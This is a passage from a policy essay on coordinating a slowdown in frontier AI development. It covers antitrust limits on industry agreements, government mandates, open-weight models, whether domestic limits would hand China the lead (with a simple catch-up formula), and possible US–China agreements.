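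Another contributor argued that antitrust law might forbid developers from agreeing to delay their models, even if a judge believed that the delay would save lives. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The Society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the Court would not accept public safety as a defence for suppressing competition.

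Antitrust law would not rule out all cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. An earlier article in Lawfare recommends that the Department of Justice and the FTC promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, and that Congress create safe harbours. Sharing a method for testing models would fit such guidance fairly easily, but a joint promise not to train better models for six months would be harder to defend.

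A government mandate avoids most of the antitrust problem. Companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, and they may lobby for it together. Short of a mandate, the Defense Production Act gives companies that join a government-approved voluntary agreement a defence against antitrust claims. One of the Chamber's contributors preferred regulation in advance on the grounds that the major developers had already shown they would not put safety first on their own.

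### Developers outside the agreement

Developers gain by staying out of an agreement, and a voluntary one covers only the companies that sign. A law can cover any company that trains a model above a certain level, including a start-up founded the following year. Covering new companies matters because a cap that lets followers catch up also makes it cheaper to enter the field.

Open-weight models make a shared limit harder to keep, because once a developer has published a model, nobody can make every user obey a later limit. Some American companies use Chinese open-weight models to save money and avoid depending on the frontier labs. Olson expects that a serious attempt to control AI could lead to restrictions on Chinese models, which might cause many American businesses to revolt. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have both embraced open weights, so the opposition would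 have powerful leaders.

Open-weight models limit what an agreement between leading developers can achieve more than they undermine it. The leaders can still slow down when these models trail the frontier by several months. But if the leaders stopped completely, open-weight models would soon offer similar abilities to everyone, including people who ignored all safety rules.

### Whether domestic limits would give China the lead

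Amodei wants a slowdown, but he argues in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. If they slowed down more, he fears, China could overtake them and use AI to dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Chinese projects might also take the alignment risks that American companies had slowed down to avoid.

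The AI Futures Project's reply is that limits on American developers would slow China too, by leaving it less to copy. How much this helps depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Suppose that share is c. The copied part of the follower's progress slows down with the leader, so a follower L months behind a leader that slows to a fraction r of its old pace no longer catches up after L / (1 − r) months, but after

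L / ((1 − c)(1 − r)) months.

A follower six months behind a leader that is moving at half speed catches up in 12 months if it copies nothing, in 24 months if half of its progress comes from copying, and in five years if four fifths does. The formula overestimates how long the last part of the catch-up takes, because a follower that has almost caught up has little left to copy and must already be able to make progress by itself. It also assumes that China would not respond by spending more.

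The AI Futures Project is probably right that a domestic limit would provide more time than the size of the American lead suggests, though not an unlimited amount. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei now stresses other ways to restrain China and thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. On this view, export controls on chips fit well with a domestic limit because they slow the part of China's progress that does not come from copying.

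Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a small Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei suggests. A country that leads on a benchmark still needs factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers to build drones. He argues that a lead matters if it lets one side do something the other can't detect, counter or recover from. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI might escape human control and then assuming that it would obey whichever country built it.

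The risk of a pre-emptive attack is another argument against a large American lead. Bauschard cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or American interests if it believed American companies were close to AGI. A limit that let China stay fairly close could reduce Beijing's fear. This is a benefit of slowing down, though it will not persuade anyone who thinks only a large lead keeps the United States safe.

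### Washington and Beijing

The American government's reluctance to act is a bigger obstacle to a limit than the lack of technical tools. Lifland and colleagues think the government could require companies to slow down now, with very little preparation, although preparation would make the rules better and cheaper. But Trump has told companies to police themselves and vowed not to "stifle" AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent has ruled out a pause because China would not join it.

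Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley add that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead. This objection applies much more to a limit on each company's share of research compute than to a limit on capability, which lets trailing companies catch up. Karpf also notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning.

Lotz wrote at the end of November that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. The accord's signatories had already allowed for future laws, so they could support one without reversing their position.

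Talks with China have not so far produced a shared limit. Around a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps, having proposed a series of possible agreements that month, from easiest to hardest. Governments could start by banning a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could then agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other.

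If each government controlled its own developers, an agreement between the two governments would require only two parties to trust each other, instead of the ten in an agreement between companies. In the cartel model, if cheating takes four months to detect, this lowers the required δ from 0.97 to 0.84. But each government would need a way to inspect the other's data centres, and both might want to win the race more than any company does. The hotline would help them after an accident, but neither could use it to check whether the other was secretly training a more powerful model.
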